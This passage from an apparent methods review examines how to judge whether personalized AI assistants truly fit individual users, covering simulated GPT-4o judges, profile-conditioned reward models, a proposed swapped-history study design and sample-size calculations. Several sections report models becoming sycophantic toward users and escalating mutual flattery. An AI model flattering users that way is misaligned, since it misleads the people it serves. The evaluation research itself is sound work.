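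Zhang and colleagues also chose annotators partly for their agreement. In a trial of the previous task, seven people decided which facts were relevant to a question. The team removed two whose answers were far from the rest and kept three who agreed moderately well. Choosing annotators who agree is sensible when a question has a right answer, but personalization is supposed to serve differences in taste. The 54.6% therefore reflects the judgments of three fairly like-minded outsiders, who often saw no improvement. The users might have liked the personalized answers more, because they knew which details mattered to them, or less, because they found the details intrusive. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the user should ideally be the judge.

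### Simulating the participants of PRISM-X

PRISM-X can test simulated judges directly because the real users' choices are known. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographic details, statement about how an AI should behave and description of their values. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models on the same broad topic before ranking them. The comparison covers 1,855 sets of four conversations from 497 people.

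On average, the simulations ranked the models much as people did. The correlation between human and simulated scores was 0.99 for the first version and 0.98 for the second. These correlations are limited evidence of agreement, because each rests on only four models, two of which people clearly preferred. The first version also ranked the pooled model above the personalized one, while people ranked them the other way around, and this comparison matters most for individual fit.

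The simulations were much worse at predicting individuals:

| Judge | Named the person's favorite | Put a pair in the person's order | Ranked the first-listed model best | Ranked the last-listed model best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participants themselves | 68.8% | 79% | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4o, reading their conversations | 40.1% | 61% | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own | 32.3% | 56% | 44.9% | 7.2% |
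| Chance | 25% | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The figures for pairs come from converting the published rank correlation, Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

A simulation can reproduce people's average preferences without using any information about individuals. Suppose 60% of people prefer model A and 40% prefer model B. A simulator that names A at random 60% of the time reproduces those totals, but it matches each person's choice only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Always naming A would match 60%. In PRISM-X, always naming the personalized model would have been right in about a third of cases, judging by the odds of each model ranking first. The version of the simulator that held its own conversations did no better.

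The position biases help explain the pattern. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the models' positions, so a preference for whichever came first favored none of them overall, but it still made many individual rankings wrong. Without shuffling, someone running such a simulation could make almost any model win by listing it first.

The 68.8% in the first row is how often participants' rankings and ratings from the same session agreed on a favorite. It doesn't measure whether people would make the same choice weeks later, which Park and colleagues tested for survey answers. A delayed repeat would probably give a lower figure and make the simulations look less bad by comparison. But some of the inconsistency may come from using two different scales, and asking the same question twice might have produced more agreement.

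The second version also had a harder task, because GPT-4o was judging conversations the participant had never had. Those conversations were quite different from the real ones. Participants brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, and immigration, while the simulated users tended to raise subjects like remote work and universal basic income. On a ten-point scale for sycophancy toward the assistant, simulated users averaged 3.41 and people averaged 1.18.

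This made the models under test more sycophantic with simulated users than with real ones, by 0.41 points out of 10. When a real user became more sycophantic, the model tended to become more sycophantic in its next reply, but when a simulated user did, the model tended to become less so. A developer who relied on simulated users could therefore miss escalating mutual flattery that occurs with real ones.

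When GPT-4o served as the judge, it favored longer and more sycophantic conversations about as strongly as the participants did. It was instructed to choose what the person would prefer, so a perfect simulation would also reproduce that bias.

Kirk and colleagues describe their method as widely used but relatively naive. Newer simulators may do better, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The results are a reason for caution about a common practice, but they don't establish a limit on what simulation can achieve.

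### Judges with access to the person's data

A judge might do better with a person's past decisions than with a description of that person. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 32 trained annotators who compared pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. They could choose either reply or neither. Four language models then received one to eight of an annotator's judgments and predicted others by the same person.

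The experiment included a wrong-user control for the judge, in which the examples came from other annotators:

| Examples given to the model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator's own | 47.7% | 51.5% |
| Other annotators' | 45.0% | 47.1% |

Both differences are statistically significant, so the models learned something about the individual, but not much, since always predicting an annotator's most common answer worked about as well. Spoken explanations of the earlier judgments helped more than records of clicks and reading time. With eight examples and explanations, the recommended setup reached 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness.

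The annotators who most often disagreed with the others were harder to predict. When an annotator departed from the majority, the models named the right answer only 36% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among three options. He and colleagues see this as individual information that no majority prediction could supply, but the margin over guessing is small. People with unusual tastes have the most to gain from personalization, but they are also the people a simulated judge is most likely to misrepresent.

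In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) studied how a judge's verdict changes when the judge has information about the user. The judge was a reward model, a language model they had trained to predict which of two answers a user would prefer. Seven assistants answered 1,000 questions based on the logs of a Chinese chatbot, with and without a short profile of the user that covered seven broad traits, including age, region, education, phone price and how often the user gave feedback. No person compared the personalized answers with the generic ones.

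| Profile given to the judge | Preference for the answer written without a profile |
|---|---|
| None | 62.5% |
| Scrambled | about 59.2% |
| The user's own | 54.8% |

The true profile moved the judge's verdict by 7.7 points. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of that shift, so about 4.4 points depended on having the right user's profile and the other 3.3 came from having any profile at all. Even with the true profile, the judge preferred the generic answers slightly more than half the time.

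A judge without the user's profile probably underestimates personalization, because it can't tell why an answer is unusually simple or technical. Giving the judge the profile may lead it to overestimate personalization instead, because the assistant and the judge then rely on the same few traits. If those traits give a misleading picture of the user, the assistant may tailor its answer to that picture and still be rated highly.

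Some of the preference for generic answers may be a preference for longer ones. Six of the seven assistants tended to write shorter answers when they had the profile, and the more an assistant shortened its answers, the less the judge favored them (a correlation of 0.96 across the seven).

Hong and colleagues checked the judge against real users' recorded preferences on 800 pairs of answers. It was right 76.9% of the time without a profile and 81.9% with one. Nearly all the improvement came from pairs that differed in style or in respect for the user's long-term preferences. Ten human annotators averaged 82.7% without seeing any profile.

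That is far better than the 63.3% in the experiment by Dong and colleagues, but the tasks were very different. Human reviewers had approved the 800 pairs, and in each pair one answer was better for an identifiable reason. Strangers can often tell which answer a user will choose when the other misses the point of the question. The result doesn't establish that strangers, or the reward model, can choose between two good answers that differ only in how well they suit the user.

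### What a test outside the user's account misses

Even a perfect judge needs to see the output that users actually get, but developers usually test a model by sending it questions one at a time through a programming interface, with no account or history. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) compared answers obtained this way with those people get in their own accounts. They asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to log in, paste in 13 prompts and copy back the answers, then sent the same prompts to the same models through the interface.

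The answers varied much more in users' accounts. When the prompt asked for five companies, the answers without an account listed Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%. In users' accounts, the figures were 35% and 37%. One medical question with four options got all four answers across users' accounts, although Wang and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that the models already answered inconsistently.

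These differences may not come entirely from personal histories, because a chat application can add its own instructions and features. Isolating the effect of personalization would require a comparison with accounts that had no history. The experiment measured how much answers varied but didn't ask users which ones they preferred.

Wang and colleagues also tried to imitate real accounts by giving the models other people's old conversations or a description of a user. Answers based on the descriptions tended to vary more than those from the real accounts. Adding a profile to a test can therefore make the answers vary without making them resemble what users see. Outsiders who want to judge a deployed system need answers from real accounts, which requires the users' consent because the answers may reveal private details.

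### Questions that outsiders can settle

Outsiders are most useful when the question has an answer that doesn't depend on the user's taste:

| Question | Can an outsider settle it? |
|---|---|
| Is a general claim in the answer true? | Yes, with a reliable source |
| Does the history support what the system has recorded about the user? | Usually, with access to the history |
| Is the answer flattering or needlessly personal? | Often, with clear criteria |
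| Is the answer safe for this user? | Often, with the relevant facts and expertise |
| Is what the history says about the user still true? | No, unless other records exist |
| Which of two sound answers does the user prefer? | No, they can only guess |

The annotators hired by Zhang and colleagues did the second kind of task, checking 1,983 recorded facts against the conversations they came from. They found, for example, that a model had credited a user with five years of marketing experience because of a fictional cover letter. In a small trial with 250 facts, the team used these judgments to train a checking model, which sent doubtful facts back for revision. The share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to more than 90%, though only the user could confirm that the accepted facts were true.

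Recognizing flattery requires more judgment, but written criteria help. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, six people checked a model judge's verdicts using the same guidelines as the model. Each agreed with it on 76% to 91% of the sycophancy cases and 82% to 97% of the irrelevant-personalization cases. The sample had only 34 cases of each kind, and the percentages aren't adjusted for chance agreement. Outsiders also need to see what the model is praising, because they can't tell whether calling a draft excellent is flattery without reading the draft.

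Judging safety may require both expertise and personal information about the user. A recipe with peanuts is harmless to most people, so a judge who doesn't know about the user's allergy will approve it. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) tests whether ordinary readers recognize certain behaviors in replies to people seeking emotional support, using the verdicts of two experts as the standard.

A stranger can't check many complaints about chatbots by looking up facts. Hong and colleagues built their questions from conversations in which users had given negative feedback, and classified what had gone wrong. Factual errors accounted for 6.8% of the cases, while excessive length and poor formatting together accounted for 34.7%. Whether an answer is too long depends partly on who is reading it, so a stranger can't judge this by word count alone.

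## A study design that separates the causes

A study of individual fit needs users as judges and enough comparisons to separate fit from other reasons they might prefer an answer. Published studies have used most of the necessary parts, but not all in one study. PRISM-X had a pooled model and a long delay but no wrong-user control. The marketing experiment by Kelley and colleagues included that control, using a stranger's profile, but had no pooled model.

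Another part comes from the evaluation of USERALIGN in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025). USERALIGN learns which answer in a ready-made pool a person likes best. The researchers recruited 960 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant got one question, such as what to cook for dinner, and chose between pairs of answers 10 or 20 times. They then compared the answer the method had selected with the model's default answer, without knowing which was which. Among people who used USERALIGN and followed their own taste, the selected answer won 85.8% of the food comparisons and 82.4% of the image comparisons. An answer drawn at random from the same pool won 43.8% and 42.3%.

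The random-answer control rules out the possibility that the whole pool was better than the default. But participants may have converged on an answer that almost anyone would like. About twelve people per condition worked on each question, so the team could have tested this by showing each of them the answer another participant had arrived at. Participants also made their training and test choices on the same question within about 7.5 minutes, after reading that the system "aims to provide personalized content".

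### From recruitment to the final comparison

The following study combines these parts. It tests an assistant that adapts to a person's past ratings, and it begins with 1,300 people.

1. In week 0, participants write twelve questions of their own and rate four answers to each. They also describe how an assistant should answer them, and choose between ten fixed pairs of answers that they will meet again later. The researchers then freeze these histories and train a pooled model on all the ratings.
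2. For the next eight weeks, a random half of the participants use the personalized assistant for 15 minutes a week. The other half have supplied the same data but don't use it.
3. In week 10, the researchers invite everyone back, including people who stopped using the assistant. They match those who sign up into pairs who asked about similar subjects, and each person's history serves as the wrong-user control for the other.
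4. Participants write 14 new prompts. For each one they choose between two answers, in random order and without model names. Six prompts compare their own history with their partner's. Two each go to own history against the pooled model, own history against the generic model, partner's history against the pooled model, and pooled against generic.
5. At the end, participants judge the ten fixed pairs again, and the researchers explain the whole study.

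The delay matters because a passing mood can affect both the history and the test. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives a simple model. If a temporary state affects a share f of the ratings and changes the chance of a given preference by δ, the average shifts by f × δ. If f is 30% and δ is 10 percentage points, the shift is 3 percentage points, and collecting more ratings in the same conditions doesn't reduce it.

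A partner who is too similar to the participant would hide real fit, so researchers should match people on the subjects of their questions but ignore how they rated the answers. When Liu and colleagues matched single records this way, the replacements differed from the originals by 0.04 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.18 for random replacements. Some partners will still share a participant's taste by chance. If a fifth of them do, the measured fit will be about a fifth too small.

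The researchers also vary what participants believe. A random half see no labels. The other half see the label "uses your earlier ratings" on one randomly chosen answer in each pair. Many of these labels are false, so the researchers need approval from an ethics committee. Afterwards, they tell participants which labels were false and why, and let them withdraw their data. They could avoid deception by announcing in advance that some labels are wrong, but participants would then trust all the labels less.

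### What each comparison can establish

| Comparison | What it isolates | What remains mixed | Result against individual fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own history vs partner's | Knowledge of this person beyond their subjects | Benefit of the right history, harm from the wrong one, recognition | Close to 50%, with a narrow interval |
| Own history vs pooled model | Gain over a good model without personal data | Fit, having any history at all, differences in training | Close to 50% |
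| Partner's history vs pooled model | Effect of a history that belongs to someone else | General benefit and harm from poor fit | As high as own history vs pooled |
| Pooled vs generic model | Gain from everyone's preferences | General quality, topic match, length, flattery | As high as own history vs generic |
| Label on own answer vs label on the other | Belief that an answer is personalized | Sincere liking and wish to please | Own history wins only with the label |
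| Assistant's users vs people who only supplied data | Effect of eight weeks of use | Preference shift, learning, familiarity | Own history wins only among users |

The comparison of own history against the partner's is the main one, because swapping the histories both ways cancels differences in general quality.

Suppose a participant's own-history answer wins 65% of the time when it has the label and 49% when the partner's answer has it. The average, 57%, estimates the preference for the own-history answer when belief is balanced between the two answers. Half the gap, 8 points, is the effect of the label. If the rates were 58% and 42%, the average would be 50% and participants would be following the labels alone.

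If participants recognize details from their own lives, labels can't fully balance their beliefs about which answer is personalized. In PRISM-X, 71% of the participants Kirk and colleagues asked felt able to tell the models apart, but they may not have known which one was adapted to them. A better test is to show some participants new pairs of answers and ask only which answer used their history. If they are right about half the time, recognition can't explain much of the preference. The pairs have to be new because liking an answer can make it seem personalized.

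### Three ways to get 66%

In each of these invented results, a study that compared only the personalized and generic systems would report the same win rate. All the figures come from participants who saw no labels, and the first three rows average over all of those participants.

| Comparison | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own history vs generic | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Pooled vs generic | 64% | 57% | 57% |
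| Own history vs pooled | 52% | 59% | 59% |
| Own vs partner's history, people who only supplied data | 50% | 58% | 51% |
| Own vs partner's history, users of the assistant | 50% | 58% | 59% |

In pattern A, the assistant is better for nearly everyone. Participants like the pooled model almost as much, and a partner's history works as well as their own. The developer could release the pooled model and stop storing personal histories, unless the histories are useful for something the study didn't test, such as remembering allergies.

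In Pattern B, people prefer answers based on their own history to answers based on the history of someone with the same interests, even if they have never used the assistant. This is good evidence of individual fit. If the result still holds after the recognition test, the developer can reasonably say that the system has learned something about these people's tastes.

Pattern C looks just like B until the researchers separate the two groups. People who only supplied data hardly care whose history the assistant has, so the week 0 ratings apparently contained little useful information about them. The users came to prefer their own version during the eight weeks, and the ten fixed pairs can help explain why. If the users' choices have moved toward answers in their assistant's style, and the other group's have not, the users' taste has probably changed. If the users' choices have not changed,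 they may simply have got used to their own version. In both cases, the 66% would poorly predict how new users will react on their first day.

### How many people

Choices by the same person tend to resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number of choices by different people. With n people, m comparisons each and a correlation of r between two choices by one person,

effective comparisons = nm / (1 + (m − 1)r)

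Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, credits the measure to Kish. In a study the size of DITTO, 16 people make 20 comparisons each, which produces 320 choices. If r is 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, and the 320 choices give about as much information as 67 independent ones. At a win rate of 60%, the 95% margin of error is then about 12 points, instead of the 5 points that 320 independent choices would give, and the interval includes an even split.

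Adding comparisons from the same people soon stops helping, because the effective number can't exceed n/r, however large m becomes. For these sixteen people, that limit is 80.

Detecting a true win rate of 53% takes about 2,200 independent comparisons. That gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference from 50%. A win rate of 55% takes about 780. With ten comparisons per person, the number of people needed depends heavily on r:

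| Correlation r | People needed to detect 53% | People needed to detect 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 220 | 78 |
| 0.05 | 319 | 113 |
| 0.1 | 418 | 148 |
| 0.2 | 616 | 218 |

Researchers rarely publish r for paired choices. In PRISM-X, the correlation between one participant's ratings on the 100-point scale was 0.22 to 0.25, but much of this arises because some participants rate more leniently than others, which doesn't affect paired choices. For the first choices between the personalized and pooled models, the published p-value implies about the same standard error as independent choices would give, so r was probably close to zero. r should be higher for a system that suits some people much better than others.

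With r at 0.1, the study needs about 195 returning people in each of its four groups (with or without labels, with or without use), or 780 in total. If each person compares their own history against their partner's six times, the study can detect a win rate of 55% within any one group and about 52.5% across all four. Differences between groups are harder to detect, and the study could find an effect of use only if use changed the win rate by about 5 points or more.

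Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, recommends aiming for a 90% chance of detecting a difference, which takes about 2.63 / (win rate − ½)² comparisons, or 2,900 for a win rate of 53%. The pilot Lee suggests for estimating the win rate, with 30 to 100 judgments, is too small to do so reliably. In Lee's example, a pilot win rate of 56% from 50 judgments leads to a plan for 731 comparisons, but the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 70%, so the right number could be less than a hundred or many thousands. It is safer to decide in advance what difference would matter and use the pilot to check the instructions.

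Lee rightly warns that an inconclusive result doesn't mean two systems are equally good. Evidence against individual fit requires an interval that excludes any difference large enough to matter. If the full study found a win rate of 50.5% for a person's own history against their partner's, the interval would run from about 48.7% to 52.3%, which would rule out a win rate of 53%. With the same result, a study with 67 effective comparisons could not rule out even 60%.

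### Prompts are a sample too

Developers want to know how an assistant will do on questions people haven't asked yet, so the prompts in a study are a sample, just as the people are. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a paper on reasoning, similarly notes that researchers who study a few logic puzzles usually want to draw conclusions about all such puzzles.

Suppose everyone judges the same 20 prompts and the personalized system's true win rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 points. Even with a million raters, the choice of prompts alone contributes a standard error of 10/√20, or 2.2 points. Such a study can't reliably detect a win rate of 53%, which would take nearly 90 prompts.

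The subjects of the prompts can matter even more. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares nine pairs of closely ranked models on a test with questions from 14 subjects. Allowing for the similarity of questions within a subject multiplied the number of questions needed by a median of 1.88, but by 31.5 for one pair, whose difference came mostly from particular subjects. A personalized assistant could easily show the same pattern, for example by doing well only on recipes.

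In the proposed study, participants write their own prompts, so new people also bring new prompts. This makes the result easier to generalize but also noisier. Lee found that a carefully chosen set of questions had 1.5 times less variance between prompts than the open-ended comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public site for rating models. But fixed questions often concern things a participant doesn't care about, which makes them a poor test of personalization.

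*Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, such as 40 people each responding to 40 items. A preference study needs more observations to detect small differences, because a choice between two answers contains less information than a time in milliseconds.

The standard analysis is a mixed-effects model, which estimates the average win rate and how much results vary between people and between prompts. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises also letting the effect of a condition vary between groups, where the data allow it. Here, the effect of the label would vary between people.

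Researchers can use a bootstrap to see how much the win rate varies. They draw participants at random with replacement, recalculate the win rate, and repeat this thousands of times. Partners should stay together in each draw because they judge versions built from the same two histories, which links their choices. A free software library, *evalci* (2026), can run this kind of bootstrap and correct for testing several comparisons at once.

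### Cost, dropout and borrowed histories

PRISM-X paid participants £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes, or about £5,500 for all 530 people. At the same rate, and assuming two 45-minute sessions, the proposed study would cost about £34,000 before platform fees and computing. Nearly half of that would pay for the eight weeks of use. A team testing a system nobody has used before can leave out those eight weeks and still measure individual fit.

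Dropout is the greater risk. Only 35% of the original PRISM participants returned after about 22 months. Those who did were somewhat older, with the share aged 18 to 24 falling from 19.8% to 14.9% and the share aged 55 to 64 rising from 13.1% to 18.1%. The proposed study assumes that 60% will return after ten weeks.

If those who return prefer their own history 58% of the time, the people who stayed away would have to prefer it only 38% of the time for the figure among all 1,300 to be 50%. That is hard to believe of people who only supplied data, since they had no experience of the assistant that could have put them off. It is more plausible among its users, because those who disliked it had a reason to leave. Researchers should therefore compare return rates between the groups, pay everyone equally for the last session, and check whether the model was equally good at predicting the held-out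 week-0 ratings of returners and non-returners.

Swapping histories creates a privacy problem that an ordinary same-user study doesn't have. Ben could learn about Ana's divorce or illness from an answer based on her messages. Ratings are safer than messages because they contain few facts, and people are more willing to share them. PRISM-X participants gave personalization from ratings an average acceptability of about 73 out of 100, compared with 64 for personalization from their full chat history. They were judging the use of their data for their own benefit, so they might well be less happy about a stranger seeing the results. The researchers need separate consent for the swap.

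If the system uses messages, the researchers should remove names and other identifying details from both partners' histories. Removing them only from the partner's history would give the participant's own history an unfair advantage. With the details removed from both, the study would measure how well the assistant fits the participant's tastes, but not the value of remembering facts. The researchers can test that separately by checking whether the assistant gets facts right.

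### Is the full design too artificial?

People don't normally use an assistant by choosing between anonymous answers, and a real assistant keeps learning after week 0. Freezing the history probably makes personalization look less useful than it would be in a product, and judging single answers may miss benefits that build up over a long project. These are good reasons not to treat the win rate as a forecast of user satisfaction, but they are weaker objections to comparing the two histories, because both versions work under the same restrictions.

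A developer with a live product can make part of the study more realistic by randomly giving some consenting users the pooled model for a few weeks and recording how much they edit its answers or how long their tasks take. Swapping one user's personalized model for another's should stay in a controlled study, because someone who asks for medical advice in their own account should never get an answer based on a stranger's history.

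A more practical objection is that the study takes ten weeks, and the model may be out of date by the time the results arrive. But developers can reuse the ratings and matched pairs with a newer model, and most would learn more from a smaller study that they repeat.

### A version for a small team

A small team can start with the swap, because it needs no additional training. The team recruits about 150 people for a half-hour session, invites them back two weeks later, and matches 100 of those who return into 50 pairs. Each person writes twelve new prompts, eight to compare their own history with their partner's and four to compare it with the generic system. There are no labels, and the instructions don't mention personalization. The last few minutes are for the recognition test. Paying participants at PRISM-X's rate would cost about £1,500.

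If r is 0.1, eight comparisons per person give about as much information as 470 independent comparisons, enough to detect a win rate of 56% or 57%. The team could find substantial individual fit but not rule out a small amount. It also couldn't tell whether a pooled model would please people just as much, so it should add a pooled-model arm before deciding that storing personal histories is worthwhile.

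Much smaller studies also risk too many false positives. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 independent groups for standard errors that allow for clustering. With 11 to 20 groups, tests that should give a false positive 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. A team that can recruit only 16 people would do better to publish each person's results and treat the study as a pilot.

### What any same-user study should report

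- how many people supplied data, returned and entered the analysis, and how the returners differed from the rest
- what the conditioning history contained, and how long before the test the researchers collected it
- whether participants' data were in the training set, and whether they had used the system before
- who wrote the test prompts, how many there were, and how much they overlapped with the history
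- what each comparison system was, and what personal data it had
- how the researchers chose the other person in a wrong-user control, and how similar the two histories were
- the exact instructions, including anything participants learned about personalization
- how often participants could tell which answer used their history
- the win rate against each system separately, with the number of ties and failed answers
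- an interval that allows for repeated choices by the same person and repeated use of the same prompts, along with the estimated r
- the spread of win rates across people, so that readers can see whether the system fails some of them
- how often participants made the same choice again
- the average length of each system's answers, and the win rate among pairs of similar length
- which comparison the researchers named as the main one before they saw the results
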